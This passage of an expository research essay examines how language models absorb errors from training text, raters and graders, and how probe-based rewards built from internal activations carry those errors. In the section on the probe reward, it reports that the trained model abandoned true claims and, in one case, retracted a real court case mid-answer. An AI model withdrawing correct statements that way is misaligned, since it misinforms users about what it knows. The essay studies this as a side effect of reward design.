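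This result might overstate how general the effect is. Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could learn to answer "no" by habit. On a different set of misconceptions, the improvement from 54% to 59% was well within the margin of error.

A probe could also predict, from the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is somewhat better than guessing. If the wording of a question affects which persona the model adopts, then someone who asks about tablets in the style of a forum post may get the kind of answer found on a forum.

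To link personas to the training text, Joshi and colleagues built a small arithmetic dataset with simulated authors. Every operator had a "true" meaning, such as addition, and a "false" one, such as subtraction. In one version, some authors used the true meaning for nearly all operators and others used the false one. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. The network had to predict how a mostly truthful author would use an operator it had never seen that author use. It predicted the true meaning in the first version but tended to predict the false one in the second, because there it copied the author who used the other operators most similarly.

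In the first version, a probe could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's representations, whichever kind of author was writing. The network apparently computed both answers and then output one depending on the author.

However, the experimenters decided which meaning to call true. In their probing experiment, two authors were truthful and two were not, with mirror-image habits, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have left the training text looking the same. The network could learn from the text that there were two camps, but not which one was right.

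### True statements that occur together

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can separate true from false statements without clues from style if true statements appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A passage that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so recognizing the first claim as false helps the model predict the second.

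Their evidence that this happens in real text is weak. Among events mentioned in 2,913 news articles, about 2% were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels normally record whether the article says an event happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labeled false, so the figures may only show that negative statements cluster.

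The toy model is more informative. Each training example pairs two subjects with two attributes, for instance "The capital of France: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the experimenters replace both with random ones. A model that has worked out which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. With many possible attributes, the saving approaches

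$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. That is a full bit when half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even this small benefit was enough for the network to learn to separate true examples from false ones. With 99% true examples, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. For thousands of steps after that, it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first one was wrong. At around 7,500 steps, a simple probe could suddenly distinguish true examples from false ones, and the network became less confident after a false first attribute.

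The network compares two attributes by retrieving the one it has memorised for the first subject and subtracting the one it has just read. The resulting numbers are small if the attributes match, because they largely cancel, and large if they don't. Normalisation, a standard step, then rescales these numbers to a fixed overall size, which makes the prediction of the next attribute sharper after a match and flatter after a mismatch. It also puts true and false examples on opposite sides of a boundary that a linear probe can find.

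Something similar may happen in real models. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting the model's representations in the direction that separates true from false sentences restored some of the probability lost after the false ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data, so their network detects whether a statement agrees with the rest of the corpus. In their toy world, agreement coincides with truth because false attributes are random, so no single falsehood is common. If 60% of the examples instead came from authors who shared the same false beliefs about these attributes, the network would memorise the false attributes, and correct statements would conflict with what it had memorised. A probe might separate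 true and false statements just as cleanly, but with the labels reversed.

### Reliability as agreement with the majority

Experiments with conflicting sources suggest that real language models also give more weight to sources that agree with others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on contradictory biographies of invented people. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts the higher probability 64% of the time. It also favoured newspaper style over social media style and correct spelling over bad spelling, both by about 60 to 40. In a second experiment, the competing facts came from invented newspapers, and plain biographies of other people supported one newspaper more often than the other. The model came to favour the newspaper with more support, and this training could even reverse preferences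 formed in pretraining.

Source labels can have the same effect. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) marked statements with one of two meaningless strings. One string always marked statements that were consistent with the other training data, and the other always marked statements that were not. When the model was then trained on new statements marked with each string, it learned more from those with the reliable string. The difference was small, but it grew when the strings had predicted reliability better. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that marking useful text, as a domain name like wikipedia.org would, helps a model learn more from it when the rest of the data is junk.

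Judging sources by agreement is circular in the same way as the Dawid-Skene method, which underrated the pharmacist. Training on a corpus may avoid this error because a corpus covers so many topics. Suppose only 2% of topics are misleading and a textbook is right about everything. The textbook agrees with the majority on 98% of topics, while forum writers agree with it on 90%, whether or not the topic is misleading. The textbook therefore earns more trust, which can carry over to its claims about methotrexate. In the rater pool, a fifth of the items were misleading, which was enough to make the method underrate the pharmacist.

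The trust may not carry over strongly enough to correct common mistakes. A 60 to 40 preference would not be enough for a correct claim to prevail over a mistake repeated ten times as often. Models can also fail, when they read, to rely on sources they can recognise as good. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave several models contradictory sources and found that none consistently believed the trustworthy one. Llama models tended to believe whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often believed the last. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

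## Errors that whole populations have written down

Giving extra weight to reliable sources can correct a model's error only if some source has the right answer. This can work for the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because plenty of sources say it doesn't. But sometimes experts share the public's mistake, or have one of their own, and the model learns it from their textbooks.

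### Misconceptions that experts have corrected

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which the persona experiments used, tests popular misconceptions with 817 questions. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The mirror breaks, but many people have written that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model tested, the largest version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, compared with 94% for a person.

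Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Small models may have had an unfair advantage, because a vague or irrelevant answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form, and larger models did better on those. Size had made the models better both at answering questions in general and at reproducing what people wrongly believe.

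The test is somewhat biased against GPT-3 because Lin and colleagues dropped many early questions that GPT-3 reliably got right. They did not use GPT-J to select questions, though, and it showed the same trend.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggests how later models improved. After pretraining alone, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but RLHF then raised its score a lot. Raters are unlikely to have taught it each fact about mirrors and knuckles, so the network probably already had most of the right answers and learned to give them. The raters helped here because most of them know that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck, or can look it up in a minute, whereas most don't know methotrexate doses and can't check them that quickly.

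The same test can't show much about the newest models. Its questions and answers have been on the web since 2021, so those models were probably trained on them. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without using the question. Today's leading chatbots rarely repeat misconceptions this famous, but we couldn't infer from a high score how they handle obscure ones.

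### When the profession was wrong

In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues asked 222 white medical students and residents about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. About half thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted that Black people have thicker skin, as did 58% of white laypeople in a separate sample. Trainees who accepted more false statements tended to underrate a Black patient's pain and recommend less suitable treatment.

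By these figures, a vote would have rejected the claim about skin among the residents and accepted it among the laypeople, so the belief was a common minority error in the first group and a pool-wide error in the second. Medicine's official formulas are a better example of medicine as a whole being wrong than the survey, though the survey is often cited as evidence of that.

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys filter it. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised an estimate of 55 to 64, above the threshold of 60 that doctors use in diagnosing chronic kidney disease, so two patients with the same blood test could get different diagnoses. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

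The multiplier came from a real pattern in the study data, where Black participants had better kidney function on average than expected from their creatinine levels. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but there was little evidence for this. The new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients, whereas the old one slightly overestimated it, so the argument was partly about which error does more harm, which more measurement can't settle.

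Two years later, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, put nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude, five times each. All four models sometimes repeated debunked claims about race, on subjects such as skin thickness and lung capacity. Answers to the same question sometimes changed between runs, as one would expect of a model that has learned both the debunked claims and their corrections. The new kidney equation was two years old, while the old one had accumulated in papers, online calculators and lecture notes for over a decade. A model that weighted these sources by quantity would give the outdated answer, so it has to learn that a recent guideline replaces any number of older ones.

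The models in that study are now obsolete. A newer paper, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025), tested decisions instead of stated facts. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBT groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. No textbook gives that advice, and if the models learned it from records of how doctors behave, there may be no false sentence for a better source to contradict.

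### Models that stop in 1930

Nobody can list the mistakes that everyone makes today, but we can easily list some from 1930. A model trained only on text from before then is in the same position with those mistakes as a current model is with ours.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of this kind, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, so that differences between the two should come from the text. Talkie scored lower on tests of knowledge, but dropping the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from the range of subjects in the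 training text and from poor transcription. In a controlled experiment, text from conventional scanning software was 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same works, and automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

The report on Talkie covers language, arithmetic, knowledge, programming and historical events, but it doesn't test the model's scientific or moral beliefs. The closest test measures how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events are to the model. Surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes a conversation in which Talkie predicted that no second world war was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its output also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe.

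Talkie should have no information about that war, but Levine and colleagues found that it has some, along with facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get into an old corpus through misdated files or through introductions that editors added decades later. The leaked text evidently wasn't enough to change the answer about war in that conversation, but leaks matter more when testing whether a model can make discoveries. If such a model described nuclear fission, which physicists discovered in 1938, the description might come from its own reasoning or from a leaked footnote.

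Modern opinions could also enter through the chat version's training, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied practice conversations. Levine and colleagues accept that this shapes the model in ways that don't belong to 1930. For example, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after this process. A base model that learned the beliefs of one period can therefore pick up those of another from the grader that computes its reward. Researchers who want to study the beliefs of 1930 would do better to question the base model.

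*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used the chat version to study people's views of the past. Its 240 participants talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5, then predicted whether the model would call contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral, presumably because they found some of its verdicts harsh or wrong. But Yakura and colleagues caution that the model's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed. The people whose writing was published were also an unusual group.

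Modern models may even be better guides to old beliefs. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, recent reasoning models score above 90% on questions of knowledge and on filling in missing passages. *Chronologic* finds that Talkie is not particularly strong when it has to write its own answers and is only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. Talkie was bound to struggle because it is smaller and its chat training was awkward, but there may be another reason. People who share a mistake seldom describe it as one. Later writers explain what the mistake was and why people made it, so text written after the correction contains more information about the error than text written before.

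### Attempts to reach later discoveries

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have built models that would suit such a test. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. They compiled 2,344 events to check what it knows and whether its knowledge stops in the right year. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the idea to Classical Chinese.

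GPT-1900, a smaller model, comes closer to attempting what Hassabis proposed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that the developer used reinforcement learning to train it to explain observations that nineteenth-century physics can't, such as the photoelectric effect and the spectrum of light from hot objects. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But the developer chose the observations and presented them as contradictions, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to notice which of thousands of odd results mattered. Leakage is a problem here too, because the standard GPT-1900 base model learned from some text written after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

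A still smaller experiment, in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), tested whether a language model could get from an Earth-centred universe to a Sun-centred one. The model had 110 million parameters and was trained on about 30 million tokens of text that contained only the old view. It occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it could barely state the old theory, so this wasn't a rejection of it. Only 3.3% of its answers were geocentric to begin with, and the share fell to 1.9% after further training on geocentric astronomy. The paper concludes that the results don't demonstrate coherent reasoning towards heliocentrism, and suggests that so small a model can't keep an explanation consistent over several sentences.

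In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested a simpler discovery, the number zero. Models the size of GPT-2 could not work out how zero behaves from arithmetic that didn't include it, with or without earlier training on ordinary language. They could learn it from examples, though. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds, and the models with language training needed about half as many. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what a frontier model could do with the same text. There also isn't enough of that text to train a frontier model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT.

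### What could expose an unnoticed error

Even when almost everyone is wrong, someone may have published the right answer. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea for the next half century. Talkie's corpus must contain both sides of this dispute, but also thousands of dissenters who were wrong, such as believers in perpetual motion. A model will therefore make errors if it favours claims either because most people accept them or because they dissent from the majority.

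A contradiction between two things that the majority accepts is a better reason to take a dissenter seriously. Geologists knew that South America and Africa had the same fossils, and many explained this by land bridges that had since sunk into the Atlantic. Many also accepted that continents float on denser rock, in which case a bridge made of continental rock could not have sunk. Wegener pointed out this conflict, and a careful reader of the 1930 literature could have found it too. Asking Talkie which side it takes would be an easy test. But the same reader would also have found a good objection from Harold Jeffreys, who calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to move a continent. The question was settled in the 1960s by new measurements of the sea floor, which the earlier literature did not contain. The decisive evidence about stomach ulcers also came from new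 observations, in that case of patients' stomachs.

Mathematics is different, because a proof needs no new observations. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three conjectures that nearly all specialists believed. Bill Gasarch had drafted the case for them two years earlier, and Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints the unpublished draft unchanged. One conjecture concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A known method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers, and the conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent. Gasarch gave two reasons for believing this: many people had tried and failed, which he admitted is not mathematical evidence, and it was his personal opinion. Anthropic then obtained a method that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. (For a million numbers, that saves around 1%, if the two methods are otherwise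 equally fast.) Anthropic also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995.

The third conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis says that for some constant $c > 0$, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for a formula with $n$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm needs

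$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a much smaller factor. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large enough formulas it drops below $cn$ for every $c$. A fourth conjecture that Gasarch favoured, about a problem called Unique Games, turned out to be true.

These refutations are the best evidence that a model can overcome a corpus-wide error. The systems had presumably been trained on many papers that relied on the conjectures and few that doubted them. But the papers also called them conjectures, so the text didn't present them as settled. A mathematical result can also be checked without relying on what people find plausible. OpenAI published a version of its proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, and two mathematicians soon wrote simpler proofs.

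Correcting one mistake doesn't correct the conclusions people drew from it. For 25 years, researchers proved results of the form "if the exponential time hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard too". Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that these conclusions have lost their support but haven't become false. For example, OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. A model that has learned thousands of such conclusions would have to lower its confidence in each one without treating them all as false.

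The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's AI disproved in November 2026, was not an error that researchers shared. It says that on a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, the number of edges one must follow to get from any corner to any other is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, mentions a 2010 collaboration that set out to prove or disprove it. The case does show how far reasoning can go beyond observation. Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample from the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, so no computer search could have found it.

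Outside mathematics, a model that proposes new truths will also propose new falsehoods. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, start from an old statistical estimate. If 150 of 1,000 documents each state a fact that no other document in the collection states, then the chance that the next document contains an unseen fact is about 15%. A well-calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly that much probability in total. Some of these statements are plausible candidates for discovery and the rest are arbitrary. If the candidates that the model produces are true with an average probability of $\gamma$, then the expected ratio of discoveries to false candidates is

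$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.2$, there are four false candidates for every discovery. Experiments agreed with the theory's main prediction. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once found more of the chemical formulas and DNA changes published after the models' knowledge cutoff.

The model can't distinguish the true candidate from others that are equally plausible, and neither could a reward read from its representations. Someone has to make the material or run the assay to find out which is true. The theory also assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so it describes how a model might add to that text but not how it might correct errors in it.

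### Mistakes about values

People can also be wrong about what is good, or at least later generations often think so. A model that learns from such people first has to decide which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observed behaviour is $p(R)$. The raters who approve the daily dose of methotrexate may want patients to live and be mistaken about the dose. They may also make no mistakes and simply like answers that recommend daily tablets, or they may dislike such answers and always choose the opposite of what they want. All three descriptions predict the same approvals and can be made to predict the same choices in every other case,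 so more data of the same kind can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest theory that fits a person's behaviour doesn't help identify what the person wants. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse. It is almost exactly as simple, because reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols. A description in which the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do is also about as simple as any. The description we would call correct is probably more complicated, because it has to include the person's particular biases.

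They propose adding assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. One such assumption is the test for raters' labels, under which a label is a mistake if the rater would take it back after learning the facts. No record of people's choices could prove that assumption.

Another reply is that people often separate mistakes from preferences, and write about it. Novels, court judgments and advice columns are full of regret and excuses, so a model trained on them should learn how people tell the two apart. I think this is right about ordinary cases, and a language model clearly starts with much more than a bare list of choices.

 

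A model learns to distinguish preferences from malfunctions from its training text, and experts have sometimes made that distinction badly. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A model trained on the psychiatry of 1960 would have learned to classify this preference as a malfunction, even from the best sources available.

Mistakes are easier to identify in games such as chess, where we know the player wants to win. A model could study the mistakes people make in games and look for the same patterns elsewhere. This may work for lapses of attention and short-sighted planning, but it's less clear that ethical mistakes follow the same patterns.

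Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that we are probably taking part in some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is that past societies kept slaves and waged wars of conquest, and most of their members sincerely thought this acceptable, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. His second is that a society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as in how it treats animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. If a society has a 95% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, its chance of being right on all of them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With thirty questions, it is about 21%.

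Independence matters here as much as it does for juries. If most of the errors would come from one fault, such as indifference to those who can't speak for themselves, a society is more likely to avoid them all than if the errors were independent. But a society with that fault will make many of them at once.

We have learned from the past, which should somewhat lower the estimate from the historical argument. We have abolished legal slavery and extended the vote, and we have better arguments and more information than our ancestors did. But the estimate can't fall to nothing, because earlier societies could also point to wrongs they had given up. Most versions of the view that morality is whatever a society accepts also allow a whole society to be mistaken about it, though some philosophers use the view to deny this. On these versions, morality depends on what people would accept if they were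 better informed and thought harder, and a society can be wrong about that.

A third reply is that great wrongs have usually had critics at the time. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery in 1688, and Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the suffering of animals matters. A model trained on the text of their day would have had the better view somewhere in its corpus, just as Talkie's corpus includes Wegener. But that view would have been harder to pick out than Wegener's, because there is no physical evidence like sea-floor surveys to test it against. Ordinary evidence can undermine a moral view that rests on a false claim of fact, such as the belief that Black patients feel less pain. For other moral views, a model has only arguments and people's reactions to them.

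Williams recommends that societies fund research into what they might be getting wrong and keep their institutions flexible enough to change quickly once they find out. A reward tied permanently to the moral concepts in text from a single year would work against that flexibility.

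## Building the reward from internal representations, and how human error enters it

To reward a model with one of its own concepts, a developer records the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text), finds the concept in them, converts that measurement into a score and trains the model on the score. Nobody has to judge outputs during training, but people make choices in every earlier step, and their mistakes can introduce errors into the reward.

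### Recording activations

The developer first chooses which text to give the model. Prasad and colleagues started with about 21,000 questions that call for long factual answers, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma 3 12B answered each question four times, and each answer contained about 65 checkable claims on average. The probes read Gemma's activations at one or two layers.

At this point nobody has marked any claim as true or false, so factual errors can come only from the model's own training, mainly from the pretraining text. A model trained on text from 1981, for example, would represent the usual mistake about ulcers as true. But Prasad and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma, which Google had already trained partly on human feedback, so raters' errors could have altered its representations before the project began. A developer can avoid this by reading the representations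 of a model that has only been pretrained.

### Fitting a probe to faulty labels

The usual way to find a concept is to fit a probe to labelled examples. Whether the labellers' mistakes get into the probe depends on their pattern. Suppose the activations contain a number $t$, which is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and a number $f$, which is 1 for fluent claims and −1 for clumsy ones. (In a real model, each would be spread over thousands of numbers.) The probe computes

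$$s = b + w_t t + w_f f$$

and approves a claim if $s$ is positive. People label 400 claims, 100 of each combination, as 1 for true or −1 for false. The developer then picks the values of $b$, $w_t$ and $w_f$ that make the squared differences between scores and labels as small as possible. If all the labels are correct, $w_t$ is 1 and the other two are 0.

Suppose 80 of the 400 labels are wrong. The errors could be spread evenly, 20 in each group, or they could all be on fluent false claims that the labellers took to be true.

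| Claims (100 of each) | Average label, scattered errors | Probe's score | Average label, patterned errors | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and fluent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| True and clumsy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| False and fluent | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| False and clumsy | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |

Scattered errors lower the weight on truth to 0.6 but give fluency no weight, so the probe still classifies every claim correctly. Patterned errors also lower the weight on truth to 0.6, but they raise the fluency weight $w_f$ and the intercept $b$ to 0.4 each. The probe then approves all 100 fluent false claims, while the labellers approved 80.

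Larger networks behave similarly, as the weak-to-strong experiments showed. They usually learn from small batches of examples. According to research summarised in *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025), the adjustments from randomly wrong labels tend to cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. Real mistakes seem to follow more of a pattern than simulated ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a test of finding names in text, in which errors made by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to overcome than simulated errors.

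A small probe can't memorise scattered errors if it has far more labels than weights, like the one in the example, which has three weights and 400 labels. Real probes often have more weights than labels. Gemma 3 12B represents each token with 3,840 numbers at every layer, so even the simplest probe, with one weight per number, can fit almost any set of labels on up to about 3,840 examples. With 1,000 labels, it could reproduce every misclick unless the developer penalises large weights or stops training early.

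Prasad and colleagues describe their probes as having extremely low expressivity, which is true only by comparison with the language model. The published design implies about 16 million weights for the probe that classifies claims as true or false, and it learned from about 4.2 million labelled claims. The probe generalized beyond those labels, because when a false claim from new answers was compared with a true one, it gave the false claim a higher probability of being false 94% of the time. But the same grader labelled the new answers, so a probe that had copied the grader's consistent mistakes would also have scored well.

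### The grader's errors

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search graded every claim twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept a label only if both runs agreed. Like asking one rater twice, this removes some occasion noise, but if a popular mistake is common in the search results, both runs will probably repeat it.

Using Gemini changes which mistakes the probe can inherit. Gemini would probably have caught the daily dose of methotrexate, since the weekly dose is easy to find online. But the probe could still inherit mistakes that are common on the web or peculiar to Gemini. For example, if Gemini often marks true but obscure claims as unsupported because they are hard to confirm with a search, the probe may partly learn how well documented a claim is. Gemini could also answer that it had insufficient information, which should reduce this problem.

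Gemini also graded the final results, using the same instructions and tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most labels consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand and repeated the searches, but they don't report how many labels were wrong. The 58% reduction in hallucinations is therefore a reduction in claims that Gemini labels as hallucinations. This is good evidence of an improvement, because Gemini with a search engine has access to a lot of information that Gemma lacks, but it can't reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

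### From a probability to a reward

When the first probes flag a claim as doubtful, the model being trained can defend, correct or withdraw it. Two more probes, also fitted to Gemini's verdicts, estimate the probability that a correction or withdrawal succeeded. The developers then have to use their own judgment to turn these probabilities into rewards.

They wanted the model to correct claims when it could, rather than withdraw them all, so a successful correction can earn up to 0.95. For a withdrawal, they subtract a penalty from the probe's estimated probability of success, then multiply the result by 0.65. They adjust the penalty during training to keep about 60% corrections and 40% withdrawals. With a penalty of 0.1, a withdrawal with a 90% probability of success earns (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, while a correction with the same probability earns 0.9. The original Gemma also judges whether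 the text is readable and specific. An unreadable attempt gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, so Gemma's errors in judging also affect the reward.

Defending a claim always earns zero, even when the claim is true and the probe was wrong to flag it. Before training, Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, depending on the run, but afterwards it stood by almost none. In one answer, the trained model was discussing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, when it wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues saw similar derailments in about 3% of answers. The model's tendency to give up true claims probably came from the developers' scoring rule, since neither the labels nor the pretraining text would teach it.

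Their headline figure counts these lost claims. The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer. With training and the probes running, that fell to about 9.6. The system then corrected or withdrew 3.1 of those, but it also wrongly gave up 0.9 true claims. That leaves 7.4 errors per answer, 58% fewer than the original model made.

Training on the reward accounts for only part of this reduction. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to Gemma without that training already cut hallucinations by about 31%. An improvement after training is also weaker evidence that a reward is good than it may seem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2026) in which even rewards unrelated to correctness improved a model's reasoning under certain conditions.

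Prasad and colleagues have better evidence from a test with no reinforcement learning. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the best was chosen either by the probes or by Gemma grading the responses in words. The probes' choice was successful about 34% of the time and Gemma's about 22%. The activations evidently contained information that Gemma did not use when it graded in words. Prasad and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as the model being uncertain whether to recall facts or make things up, as it would for fiction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes had learned from Gemini's labels and Gemma had not. But an earlier attempt to train Gemma on the correction labels had little success.

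Computing the reward for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas Gemini's search fees alone would have been about $344,000, or 90 times as much. Throughout training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model being trained could raise its score only by writing different text.

Other designs bring other people's errors into the reward. The reward in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) combines agreement with a reference answer and a penalty from a frozen critic that reads attention features, so a mistake in the reference answer directly affects the reward. Because different ways of reasoning can produce text that looks the same, *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) adds a score computed from hidden states and attention maps to the task reward, but it still needs some way to tell good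 reasoning from bad.

### Letting the model label its own examples

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained language models without a grader. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word, so it reads outputs rather than internal representations. But like a reward read from internal representations, it relies on judgments that the model learned from text, so the same errors in that text can affect both.

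The method looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ on example $x_i$ from the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

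Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two comparisons, each stated in both directions, which gives four claims to label. Honesty is either more or less harmless than lying, and writing correct code is either more or less harmless than cheating on its tests. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when honesty and correct code are both labeled more harmless. The score is then 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If honesty and cheating are labeled more harmless instead, the labels don't fit a single concept, and the model might give each a probability of 0.3, for a score of about −241. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so their scores differ only in the first term.

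There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and checks the score. It always keeps a change that raises the score. It occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

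The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on different labels. The last column is for a probe fitted without labels, using an older method, contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from people or the benchmark | GPT-4o's labels | Label-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
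| Alpaca, choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one person per item, and a majority vote of four people set the correct test answers. The model's own labels worked better than the human training labels, which suggests that the model's labels contained fewer errors specific to individual annotators. The test can't show whether they also contained fewer shared errors, because the correct answers came from a majority vote, as in Kohli's study.

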